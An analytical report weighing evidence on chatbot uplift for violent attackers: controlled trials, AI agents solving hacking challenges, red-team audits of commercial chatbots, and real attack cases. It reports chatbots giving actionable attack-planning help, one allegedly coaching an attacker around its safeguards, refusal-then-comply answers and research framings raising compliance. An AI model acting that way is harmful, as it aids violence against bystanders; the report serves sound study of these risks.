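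RAND emphasizes that novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, which it calls "onboarding" uplift. RAND thinks AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than simply making them better at every step. This fits the easier-access view, which is about people who would otherwise give up. RAND therefore advises companies to expect more persistent attackers and to keep fixing the known weaknesses that such people would try first.

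### Starting and finishing

Hong and colleagues divided the four main laboratory tasks into 22 steps. More participants completed each step with chatbots than without, except for the last step in assembling DNA, which 12 people completed with chatbots and 14 without. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports 16 of 17 steps in its own summary, rather than 21 of 22.

The score of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fourth step has also completed the first three, so a few capable people in one group can put it ahead at every step. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps put the probability that chatbots helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, which is fairly good evidence that they help with partial progress.

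The evidence that this help faded towards the end is weaker. In measuring RNA, chatbot users' lead shrank from 9 points at the intermediate goal to 4 at the final one, and in assembling DNA they went from 5 points ahead to 3 behind. But their lead grew slightly in growing cells, from 11 points to 14, and in virus production it grew from zero to 6. The virus production figures are hard to interpret because the two goals measured different things, and more chatbot users passed the final test than met the intermediate goal. The researchers also lowered the final standard for virus production to a fifth of its original level after the study, before they knew who had been in which group.

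The length of a trial can also produce this pattern by itself. Suppose a chatbot makes people 40% faster at every stage. If the trial ends while most of them are still halfway through, the difference will show up mainly in the early and middle steps. Final success is also so rare that a real gain is hard to detect. If chatbots had multiplied the completion rate for the core sequence by about 1.4, the pooled estimate, only two more people in a group of 77 would have finished. Both trials therefore provide stronger evidence that chatbots help people start than that they help people finish, but neither shows that the help stops partway.

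### Tacit knowledge and other explanations

Chatbots helped novices much more with written and computer tasks than with laboratory work. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with chatbots had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly on written and computer tasks and were more than three times as accurate, whereas the pooled laboratory estimate was 1.42 times. The usual explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. A chatbot can describe what healthy cells look like, but a beginner may need to see some to understand the description.

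Participants' opinions support this. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, and Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone work teaches sterile technique better than reading about it. This ranking may slightly understate how helpful chatbots were, since participants could divide their votes among three companies' models. Between the second and eighth weeks, chatbot users became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while people without chatbots became more convinced that one would have helped them.

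The results of the individual tasks fit the tacit-knowledge explanation less well. Growing cells depends heavily on manual skill and a trained eye, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet, and it was the task where chatbots seemed most useful. Assembling DNA also involves bench work, but it starts with an analytical problem, choosing the right pieces from a list. Chatbots should have been good at that, but their users finished no more often than anyone else. If tacit knowledge were the main obstacle, one would expect roughly the opposite. Hacking requires no manual skill, but nearly everyone failed the harder challenges. Hackers do have another kind of tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which lead is worth following, so the cyber trial doesn't refute the explanation, but it does show that a lack of manual skill can't be the only obstacle.

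The models' errors explain the DNA result better. Hong and colleagues found from the transcripts that models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Chatbot users submitted their first request for materials sooner than the other group, but were no quicker to request the correct ones. They could not recognise the mistake, much like the car buyers who accepted the wrong cargo space. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis of the transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

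Participants may also have used the chatbots badly. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it, and some people hardly used the chatbots at all. But people who used the chatbots most or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is only weak evidence against poor use as an explanation, because people ask for more help when their work is going badly, which would hide any benefit of asking. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success better. Each additional standard deviation in the score was associated with nearly twice the odds of success. This relationship looked similar in both groups, so chatbots did not noticeably make up for differences in reasoning ability.

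Low statistical power explains why neither trial could confirm a modest gain, but not why the laboratory estimate was so far below the gain on written tasks. Refusals probably slowed the half of AI users in the cyber trial who encountered them, but they are less likely to explain the laboratory result, because the models there ran without safety filters. Model errors are the explanation with the most direct evidence, at least for the DNA task. They are also the problem that AI companies are most likely to fix, because all customers dislike wrong answers.

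### Acts that need little skill

Both trials focused on tasks that most people fail. Many harmful acts are easy enough that nearly anyone who tries can carry them out, and for those, help with getting started could matter much more.

Helping people get started increases completions more when the act is simple than when it is difficult. In an invented example, a chatbot raises the share of people who start from 40% to 60%. If 90% of those who start a simple act can finish it, the share who complete it rises from 36% to 54%. If only 5% can finish a difficult act, the share rises from 2% to at most 3%, and probably less, because people who needed help to start are likely to be less capable than those who didn't. People who cite the laboratory result as evidence that chatbots make little difference to violence in general overlook this difference.

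The nearest available evidence comes from the easiest tasks in the two trials, where the results differ. Without a chatbot, 78% of participants succeeded at handling tiny volumes of liquid, which left little room for improvement, and 82% succeeded with one. The chatbot mainly saved effort, since successful participants needed a median of five attempts with it and eight without. On the easiest hacking challenge, novices may have gained 18 points from using a chatbot. Chatbots may therefore help most with moderately difficult tasks, where people often fail but are close to succeeding.

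Neither result transfers easily to a crude attack. Hourly pay gave the laboratory participants a reason to turn up each day, so the trial could not measure whether a chatbot leads people to attempt something they otherwise would not. Someone considering a crude attack may also have no practical difficulty starting. If fear of arrest is holding that person back, clearer instructions will not change much. When an attack is easy to carry out, trials that test planning and records of real attacks are more relevant than tests of laboratory skill.

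### Newer models

AI companies have since replaced the models used in both trials, and for hacking the difference is very large. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND tried the same challenges again with Sonnet and Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, a tool that lets a model work on a computer by itself. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they intervened only minimally, to deal with stalled processes. People in the earlier trial had eight hours and almost never completed the harder challenges.

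A novice using a chatbot in 2025 still had to carry out each step it explained, whereas an agent carries out the steps itself. This finding is limited because researchers, not novices, ran the agents, and nobody was defending the practice systems. RAND wants future tests to include active defenders. One model also built on another's progress on the same system, which reduced the time and cost of its run. Even so, the 2025 trial is not good evidence that beginners can't complete such attacks today.

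People still have to do laboratory work by hand, so progress there is harder to judge without human participants. SecureBio and RAND's reanalysis illustrates that progress with a mid-2025 model that recommends the wrong DNA pieces and the wrong method, and a 2026 model that gets both right. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. It reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, though models still fall short in some areas. The skill is relevant because troubleshooting depends heavily on reading ambiguous results correctly. But a model's score shows only that better advice is available, and the Oxford medical trial shows how much of a model's advice can fail to reach the user.

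No published trial seems to have repeated the laboratory test on novices with 2026 models. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, explains why in a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies launched four leading models during it. He would like to see such trials about twice a year, and considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. He also warns that nobody yet knows whether these trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside the laboratory. They would underestimate it if participants were slow to learn how to use a chatbot, and providing free equipment and materials could lead them to overestimate it, if a chatbot is less useful for obtaining these than for using them.

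Forecasters did not expect a repeat of the study to produce very different results. Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the original forecasters again after telling them the results, and the median prediction for people with chatbots was 7% success in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat found 25% success with chatbots and 5% without. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would therefore only roughly double their original estimate, presumably because an outbreak requires many other steps.

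If wrong advice was the main obstacle in 2025, the 7% forecast looks low, because the advice has since improved. Repeating the study could test this, since under that explanation many more than 16% of chatbot users should now succeed at assembling DNA. If success stays near 16% even though the models now recommend the right pieces, the difficulty probably lies in the bench work.

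## What chatbots on the market give to people who state or hint at harmful aims

A chatbot can give uplift only if it answers. Several of the trials described above removed a model's guardrails to measure the most it could contribute, and in others refusals slowed participants down. Outside a trial, someone planning an attack has to use a product that may refuse. Two audits in 2026 tested how chatbots on the market respond when a user states or hints at a wish to hurt people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, ran the first with CNN and published it in March. Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation Hadley directs, published the second in July.

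### Four messages to ten chatbots

CCDH and CNN tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Character.AI, Replika and Snapchat's My AI. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, testers posed as 13-year-old boys in November and December 2025 and worked through 18 scenarios, including school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations and bombings. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* adds that the testers planted cues a chatbot could have picked up, such as racist remarks.

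Each conversation followed a script of four messages, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. The first two suggested that the user had violence in mind, and the last two asked for practical help, for example with finding a building or buying a weapon. Testers ran all 18 scenarios twice on each product. With two requests per run, that made 72 answers per product and 720 in total.

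The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of the answers and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, a difference of only two answers. Claude refused 49 of its 72 requests, and the gap between it and those two is much too wide to be chance. CCDH's summary, which beSpacific's *Killer Apps* reproduces, lists only Claude and My AI as having "consistently refused". "Consistently" overstates Claude's record, since it did not refuse almost a third of the requests. The headline that eight in ten chatbots assist attackers also depends on CCDH's threshold, which counts any chatbot that helped in more than half of its answers.

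My AI's result is odd because Gizmodo describes the chatbot as a "wrapper" for ChatGPT, meaning Snapchat's own interface to OpenAI's model. If that is right, much the same technology mostly refused in one product and mostly helped in the other. Whether a chatbot helps would then depend on the product as well as the model, and a company could change that without training a new model.

Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional characters, encouraged violence in seven cases. In at least one of them, its content filter reacted only after the user had received the answer.

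### Willingness without a baseline

CCDH compared the chatbots with one another but not with a search engine, so its audit measured how readily they helped rather than uplift. Some of the help consisted of addresses, maps and places to buy things, which a search would have found in seconds. Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, wrote that a user can get "from a vague impulse to a more detailed, actionable plan" within minutes. The audit did not test this claim, because the testers followed a script and nobody wrote a plan.

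CCDH did not put its 36 requests to a search engine, which is a little surprising given what it wants from regulators. At a briefing in May, it argued that the European Union should designate large standalone chatbots as very large online search engines because people use them that way, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026). A conventional search engine will usually return a map of a school regardless of what the same person typed a minute earlier. If regulators are to treat the two alike, somebody should test a search engine with the same requests.

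The audit does test whether a chatbot connects a request with what the user said earlier, which a list of links can't do. Claude sometimes made that connection. When a tester asked where to buy knives, it refused and cited the earlier questions about revenge and school attacks. A chatbot that does this is more cautious than a search engine, even if the user could find the withheld information with one search.

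OpenAI and Google objected that newer models had replaced the ones CCDH tested, while Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes. The objection is fair, since the tests date from late 2025 and may not reflect how current models behave, but newer models are not necessarily stricter. CCDH had earlier asked ChatGPT questions about subjects such as self-harm and drinking, again while posing as 13-year-olds. When it repeated them after the release of GPT-5, the share of harmful responses rose from 43% to 53%, Better Internet for Kids reports. Those questions were not about violence, and CCDH judged both sets of answers itself, so the rise is weak evidence about attack planning, but it does mean that OpenAI's reply needs a new test to support it.

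### A comparison with search results

*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a press release from Tech Against Terrorism, announces a second, larger audit and gives results for almost 2,500 prompts across 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each prompt was a single question in English with no follow-up. The prompts covered 26 of the 151 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organisation has catalogued. On average, each model received about 92 prompts, or three or four for each kind of misuse.

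The models refused fully in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content. Similarly, in CCDH's audit, Copilot wrote that it needed to be careful before giving detailed advice about rifles. A tester who looked only at opening sentences to count refusals would score such answers as safe. Tech Against Terrorism judged that around a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds.

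These figures separate willingness from capability better than CCDH's do:

**share of requests that yield usable help = share answered × share of answers that are usable**

The models answered 43% of requests, counting every response except a full refusal as an answer, and about three quarters of those answers were usable. A strong model that answers only 25% of requests, but usefully in 90% of those cases, would give usable help about 23% of the time. That is more often than a weak model that answers 90% of requests but usefully in only 20% of cases, which would give usable help 18% of the time. As models become more capable, a company therefore has to refuse more harmful requests to keep the amount of usable help constant.

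The claim that answers went beyond a search rests on a separate comparison, which Tech Against Terrorism designed to answer the objection that the information was available anyway. It works as follows:

1. The testers take a prompt that they have given to a model.
2. A software agent runs equivalent web searches.
3. The test combines the results into what a competent person could have retrieved from public sources in a comparable time.
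4. A grader assesses how far the model's answer goes beyond that material.
5. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, the test also considers accuracy, because a confident but wrong answer gives no uplift.

Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about such weapons or explosives that went beyond the public material. Nine gave answers that the testers considered accurate and detailed enough to act on.

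A model that answers many questions can easily meet the "at least one" threshold. If a model received 30 questions on these subjects and went beyond the search results in only 3% of its answers, it would still have a 60% chance of doing so at least once. The count could therefore be 15 even if most models rarely go beyond public sources. One answer might be enough to matter for a weapon that could kill thousands, but a user would have to ask the right question and recognise that the answer was correct.

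The third step is open to dispute. If the search agent had only a few seconds, about as long as a chatbot takes to answer, the test mainly measured speed, whereas a result based on an hour of searching would be much stronger evidence. The agent also stands in for a "competent person", so the comparison may understate what a chatbot adds for a beginner.

The fourth step matters more for the wider disagreement. A search may turn up every fact in a chatbot's answer, but spread over six pages. Tech Against Terrorism counts help as uplift if it lets someone reach an outcome more quickly or reliably, so a grader could reasonably say that the chatbot's better-organised answer goes beyond the search. Someone who thinks the information was available anyway would say that the answer adds nothing. The finding of "a third" can't settle that argument unless the grades distinguish new content from better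 organisation.

### Who graded the answers

The press release gives averages but doesn't identify the graders, report how often they agreed, or include the prompts and answers. Judging whether an answer is "usable" takes expertise, and in Amazon's trial even specialists disagreed widely about whether a complete plan would work. Graders who know they are testing for terrorist misuse may also be inclined to see danger in a vague answer.

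Publishing the answers would spread the content the audit warns about, and publishing the prompts would let a developer train a model to refuse them without making it safer in general. Neither concern applies to the grading rules, the rate of agreement or the scores for each model and topic, and vetted researchers could regrade a sample of the answers in confidence. Regrading would be worthwhile because both organisations have a stake in the results. CCDH campaigns for regulation, and Tech Against Terrorism, which also counts more than 30 public cases of AI assisting in violence, offers to help developers build its categories into their tests.

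Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a "deliberately conservative floor" because it asked single questions and never retried after a refusal. That is a sensible description of chatbots' willingness to help, since real users can persist. It is less clearly true of uplift, because the prompts were written by people who study terrorism and know what to ask. In the Oxford medical trial, more than half of the first messages that researchers examined left out something the chatbot needed to know, and an untrained would-be attacker would probably make similar omissions.

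### An average over models is not an average over users

Tech Against Terrorism's headline figures combine all 27 models, although some have far more users than others. In an invented example, one chatbot has 90% of all users and answers 10% of harmful requests, while nine others share the remaining users and each answer 50%. The average across models is 46%, but the average weighted by users is 14%. Weighting the real figures by users could raise or lower them, depending on how the most popular products performed.

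The average also depends on which models were tested. Third parties had removed the guardrails from two of the 27 models, and those two answered nearly everything. The ranking of individual models is more informative. Tech Against Terrorism placed Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, among the safest, followed by China's MiniMax. It put two models from the French company Mistral near the bottom. Claude did well in both audits, which used different questions and judges. Open-weight models appeared at both ends of the ranking.

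Even an average weighted by users would not show what help the people of most concern can get. Someone acting on an impulse will probably use the chatbot already on their phone, so the guardrails of the most popular products are important. Someone more persistent can try several chatbots until one answers, so the help they get depends on the most permissive product they know about that is good enough to be useful.

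### Stated purposes

Tech Against Terrorism worded each request three ways, keeping the technical content the same but giving a harmful purpose, no stated purpose, or a research purpose. The models complied 17% of the time when the user stated a wish to do harm and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be doing research.

Hadley's explanation is that developers train models both to help legitimate researchers and to refuse malicious users, and that these aims conflict when a user claims to be doing research. He considers reliance on stated intent a structural weakness. It gives little protection against people who lie. Few people planning an attack are likely to say so to a company that may keep a record, so the 17% probably understates how often they would get an answer.

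But part of the gap is justified. Some people who say they are researchers are telling the truth, and a chatbot that ignored what users said about themselves would also have to ignore a threat. How much a user's stated purpose should matter depends on the content. If an answer would be dangerous in anyone's hands, a chatbot should refuse even people who say they are researchers. If a historian asks why a past attack failed, it should answer, though it should refuse the same question from someone who says they are planning an attack. Because the 42% is an average over all topics, it's impossible to tell how much of it comes from each kind of question.

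### Why protection varies by topic

The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives and other edged weapons, acquiring firearms, and improvised chemical weapons. They complied with roughly two thirds of requests about avoiding detection and some other kinds of operational planning. The roughly 2,500 responses covered 26 topics, an average of fewer than 100 each, so small differences between topics mean little. The difference between 80% and a third is too large to attribute to small samples.

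The risks companies prepare for are part of the explanation. According to GNET, companies have rigorous frameworks for catastrophic risks, backed by limited-access programmes and rewards for finding flaws, but their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, give uneven attention to extremism. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mention tests on extremism but do not define the term. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language. Without a definition, outsiders can't tell whether a good score covers requests for help with a knife attack or only requests to write propaganda.

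Explosives are a common means of attack and had the strongest protection, while improvised chemical weapons are much rarer and had some of the weakest, so the results do not divide neatly into rare and common weapons. Hadley suggests that developers built guardrails around the questions they expected people to ask, which fits the figures better. A question about a bomb sounds dangerous whoever asks it, but a question about avoiding attention could come from someone hiding from a violent former partner.

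The best reason for weaker guardrails on ordinary subjects is that so many questions about them are innocent. Suppose a chatbot receives a million questions a week about knives, ten of them from people planning an attack. A filter that blocks 90% of harmful questions and 5% of innocent ones would block nine questions from would-be attackers and about 50,000 from cooks, campers and anglers. If the chatbot instead received 1,000 questions about a dangerous laboratory technique, again with ten from people who mean harm, the same filter would block nine of those ten and about 50 from scientists. Roughly one in seven blocked questions would then be harmful, compared with one in 5,600 for knives.

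Refusing the question about knives also achieves less, because a shop's address is on any map. A company that refused questions about common means of harm would inconvenience many more people and withhold less valuable information. This is a reasonable defence of answering an ordinary question from someone who has given no cause for concern.

This defense does not cover most of what CCDH found, because the testers had hinted at violence before asking for help, which makes an innocent explanation less likely. If one knife question in 100,000 is harmful overall, but one in 100 is harmful among users who have just talked about hurting classmates, the same filter applied to those users would wrongly stop about six people for every attacker it blocked. Hints can still mislead, since a teenager may complain about bullies and then ask about a notorious shooting for a school project. But the case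 for caution becomes strong if the teenager then asks about a particular school and where to buy a weapon.

### The cost of refusing

Both audits tested only requests that the organisers considered harmful, so a chatbot that refused everything would have come first in each. Users would leave such a chatbot for more permissive rivals and lose whatever protection it gave. A fuller audit would pair each harmful conversation with an innocent one that asks for the same facts, then report how often the chatbot helped in the harmful conversations and how often it refused in the innocent ones. Without the second figure, readers cannot tell whether Claude distinguished between users better than its rivals or simply refused more.

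Refusals hurt some people who work against violence. Content moderators need to understand extremist slang, teachers may want to know what a pupil's remark refers to, and journalists ask how an attacker got past security. For specialised biology, Anthropic lets organisations apply for access to a less restricted model. Requiring an application would be absurd for a question about kitchen knives, so a chatbot answering one has little to go on except the conversation.

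Discouraging violence may be a safeguard that inconveniences innocent users less than refusal, because an unnecessary helpline number is easier to ignore than a missing answer. Security Management reports that Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses, often with details of a crisis helpline, but refused only 68% of requests, so it must have discouraged some users without refusing them. If the 12% average across all ten chatbots gives each equal weight, the other nine discouraged violence only about 5% of the time. CCDH's audit can't show whether discouragement changes anyone's mind, because its testers didn't intend to hurt anyone.

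Both audits also used short exchanges, so they can't show whether small nudges add up over a long conversation, as Hadley argues. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, has begun to examine part of this problem. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes joint work with the foundation on a benchmark that uses AI to simulate such conversations. Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, reports that the foundation's Elevate benchmark has tested 11 chatbots for radicalisation risk. Such tests can show whether a chatbot reinforces or challenges a grievance, but not whether its practical advice is better than what a search would find.

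## What known attacks and groups show about chatbot use

The testers in both audits only pretended to want to hurt people. Since January 2025, police, prosecutors and journalists have described real attacks by people who had used a chatbot while preparing. These cases are the most direct evidence about harmful users, though none has a comparison group.

### Four attacks in 2025

On 1 January 2025 a US soldier shot himself in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, and the vehicle exploded, injuring several people. Police said he had used ChatGPT to prepare, including by asking it about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already on the internet and had warned him against illegal activity.

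In April a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) mentions the magazine's earlier analysis of a year of ChatGPT conversations by the man charged with that shooting. OpenAI defended ChatGPT much as it had after Las Vegas, saying that the answers were factual and that similar information was widely available from public sources. This may well be true in both cases, but it doesn't show how long either man would have needed to find and understand the same facts by searching.

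There is less evidence about two attacks in May. A man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. According to court papers, he had asked an unnamed AI chat program about explosives. Prosecutors accused a second man of supplying materials, but he died in custody before trial. Three days after the bombing, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, all of whom survived. He had reportedly used ChatGPT during months of preparation, including for his manifesto. Help with a manifesto may matter to an attacker who wants attention, but it does not make a stabbing easier to carry out.

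In other cases the chatbot seems to have given almost no practical help. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reports that the man suspected of starting the 2025 Pacific Palisades fire in California had ChatGPT generate images of burning cities and asked it about legal responsibility for a fire. Neither would have helped anyone start a fire. The article adds that outsiders often can't tell exactly how an attacker used AI, because security agencies don't release the information.

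### Tumbler Ridge

More is public about the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and brother at home and six people at a school, then herself. Mother Jones reviewed material from her ChatGPT history and reports that between June 2025 and the attack she repeatedly asked about building and using firearms, and also discussed explosives, suicide and fantasies of mass shootings. The chatbot refused at least one request but later gave advice on the same subject. It praised things she had made and advised her how to avoid its safeguards.

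Outsiders can't check much of this. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026) noted that the magazine's first report on the conversations, in September, did not disclose its sources. The second, in November, relied partly on anonymous sources. OpenAI has kept the conversations private and did not answer the magazine's questions, so outsiders can't compare the full set of answers with what a search would have found.

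US prosecutors accuse a person from Washington State of also giving her advice, as well as money, during the six months before the attack. The two allegedly talked every day on the messaging platform Discord about weapons and possible targets, subjects she also raised with ChatGPT. The defendant has pleaded not guilty, and ChatGPT does not appear in the court papers.

If the allegations are true, removing either the chatbot or the human adviser might have changed little, because the other could have filled the gap. The Palm Springs case has the same problem because there was a second suspect. But either source of help may have mattered a great deal, for instance if the person supplied money and the chatbot answered repeated questions late at night. The public record does not show what each contributed.

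### More than 30 cases and 70 deaths

In July 2025 Jonathan Hall, the UK's reviewer of terrorism legislation, knew of only one case in which a chatbot had discussed planning an attack, Joshua Nair reported for the website LADbible. That case involved Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle. Hall conceded that the absence of attacks enabled by generative AI "could suggest the whole issue is overblown".

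A year later, Tech Against Terrorism had listed more than 30 publicly known cases of people using AI for practical help with terrorism, extremist violence or other mass attacks. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation linked them to more than 70 deaths.

Part of the difference comes from what each counted. The Las Vegas police had described their case before Hall spoke, so his definition must have been narrower. Tech Against Terrorism also includes mass violence without a terrorist motive. The number of cases probably also rose. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) summarises research by Broekaert and Webber, who found that documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025.

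Wells expected more cases because more people now use chatbots. The count would rise even if chatbots helped no attacker. Suppose 300 people attempt attacks in a year, and a tenth of them use a chatbot while preparing because a tenth of the population would use one for any project. A tracker with perfect information would record 30 cases. If chatbot use doubles the next year, it will record 60 cases from the same number of attacks. If it also tracked attackers' use of online maps, it would record far more cases of that.

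Tech Against Terrorism linked AI to attacks that killed 70 people. That figure doesn't measure AI's effect, because it would be the same if every attacker could have done equal damage without AI. To find uplift, researchers would have to show that attackers with chatbots succeeded more often or killed more people than similar attackers without them, or that chatbots led more people to attempt attacks.

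The count could also understate chatbot use. It covers only public cases, and many chat logs never become public. It also misses people who gave up after a chatbot refused to help, and people who failed because of a chatbot's bad advice before anyone noticed them.

### What would have happened without the chatbot

The trials in earlier sections suggest a way to think about individual cases. Imagine that 10 of every 100 people who attempt some act succeed without a chatbot and 15 succeed with one. Then 5 of the 15 successes, a third, depended on the chatbot. In general:

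**share of successes that depended on the chatbot = 1 − (1 ÷ relative uplift)**

The formula assumes that the chatbot never spoils an attempt that would otherwise have worked. If it does spoil some, more of the successes must have depended on it, because those successes have to offset the lost ones as well as produce the overall increase. The formula also applies if the chatbot leads more people to attempt the act.

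Suppose people who used chatbots carried out 33 successful attacks, and that chatbots increased the number of such attacks by a tenth, a relative uplift of 1.1. Three of the 33 would not have happened without chatbots, but the case files might not show which three. A company could correctly say of any one attack that there was a 91% chance it would have happened anyway. The company would still be wrong to conclude that chatbots had made no difference to the total.

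Campaigners can make the opposite mistake by treating all 33 cases as attacks that chatbots caused. A case file that shows only that someone used a chatbot is therefore weak evidence for either side. The most useful evidence would show that a person was stuck on a problem, had already searched for a solution and failed, got past the problem after a chatbot's answer, and then relied on the result in the attack. Investigators could look for each of these.

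The Tumbler Ridge attack meets part of this test. The attacker told ChatGPT about a fault in something she had made, and it offered a diagnosis and further help. Klempner and Hadley consider this kind of back-and-forth a chatbot's main advantage over a manual. The alleged accomplice said that the attacker used some of the equipment the two had discussed. But no public account shows whether the advice solved her problem, whether she had looked elsewhere first, or whether the attack would have been less deadly if the fault had remained.

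Vetted researchers could learn more by taking the questions from a real chat log and having people of similar age and education to the user try to answer them with an ordinary search engine. If most found an equally good answer within an hour, the chatbot's information probably added little. Violence prevention experts told Mother Jones that chatbots gather tactical information far more efficiently than traditional searches, and that their human-like engagement can strongly affect troubled people. This test could check only the first claim, because it would not measure encouragement.

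### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed account of chatbot use by an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. In July 2026 she published *God has helped us, and so will AI*, based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement whose insurgency in Nigeria has killed more than 35,000 people. The former members said both of the movement's factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

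According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members described using AI before, during and after operations, including to solve problems with weapons and to review what had gone wrong. They also said foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, had come to their camps to train selected commanders. Both factions then set up specialist units. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves, so they sent questions to a commander or the unit and got answers back.

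This is much more systematic than the hesitant, experimental use that Wells found in public cases. The difference may be partly due to where researchers looked. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* explains that, until Juelich's study, most evidence came from traces that groups leave in online forums and messaging channels. A unit working in a closed camp leaves few such traces.

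The interviewees mostly compared AI with what they had done before. "Trial and error can kill you," one told Juelich, according to the Washington Examiner, whereas AI was accurate. Another said that the group had lost many fighters using its traditional methods. A tool that reduced such losses would make the group more capable. But the interviewees' comparison differs from the one in the trials, where the control group had a search engine.

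It also mixes several changes together. The trainers brought laptops, encrypted connections and paid subscriptions. If a commander remembers that attacks improved after their visit, the cause could have been the chatbots, better internet access, or several days with experienced foreign fighters. To separate these effects, Juelich would have needed a comparable unit that received the trainers and laptops but no AI.

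She does not claim to have measured such an effect. Her study records former members' belief that AI made them more effective, and Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* notes that the study contains no forensic evidence or platform records to confirm their accounts. She also does not claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* quotes a passage about complex operations that "would be impossible with any single enhancement alone", but this describes several improvements working together, some of which the group might have achieved in other ways.

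The interviewees' memories may also be unreliable. ADF Magazine reports that they were last involved with the groups in 2024. Premium Times dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026, but Small Wars Journal places most of them in 2023 and 2024. If Premium Times is right, many people were recalling events from a year or more earlier. Because access to the tools was restricted, some may also have been repeating what they heard from the few who used them. The 57 interviews were with only 27 people, and repeat interviews help a researcher check whether someone's story stays the same but don't add witnesses.

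Users' enthusiasm for a chatbot is an especially poor guide to its accuracy. One former member said of AI, "We believe it knows everything." The car buyers who accepted wrong figures from GPT-3.5 were also satisfied with their results. Defectors may also exaggerate to interest a foreign researcher, or play down their own part in what the group did.

The study is still strong evidence that an armed group organised itself around chatbots. Many separate details would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, including those about the units, the subscriptions and the access rules. Organisations don't usually keep people assigned to a tool they find useless for long, although armies and companies have kept a lot of equipment that was useless.

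### Why a group differs from a lone attacker

An armed group can have expertise and opportunities to practise that a lone attacker with a search engine lacks. ASIS International puts the AI teams at five to 20 people, and a former commander described one of 23. According to Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»*, which relays reporting by Al Jazeera, their members included engineers and weapons specialists. Such people can frame a question properly and may recognise a wrong answer, the two steps at which patients in the Oxford medical trial and novices in the laboratory went wrong. A group that controls territory can also test advice and ask again, whereas Kenney's militants in Europe could hardly practise without attracting attention.

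The group lacks easy access to experts. It cannot hire a consultant or send a member to a university department to describe the problem honestly. Before chatbots, it had to wait for a foreign specialist to make a dangerous journey, but a chatbot answers the same evening. The group may therefore gain for two reasons: it has little expert help without a chatbot, and it can make good use of the answers. A lone beginner in a rich country, by contrast, usually has an excellent search engine but nobody to say whether the answer makes sense.

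Better planning also adds more successes for groups that attack often. If it turned one operation in every 20 from a failure into a success, a group that mounts 200 operations a year would gain ten successes, while someone who attacks once would be 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told reporters in an article carried by Modern Ghana that AI was less likely to produce new types of attack than to act as a "force multiplier" for abilities that groups already have.

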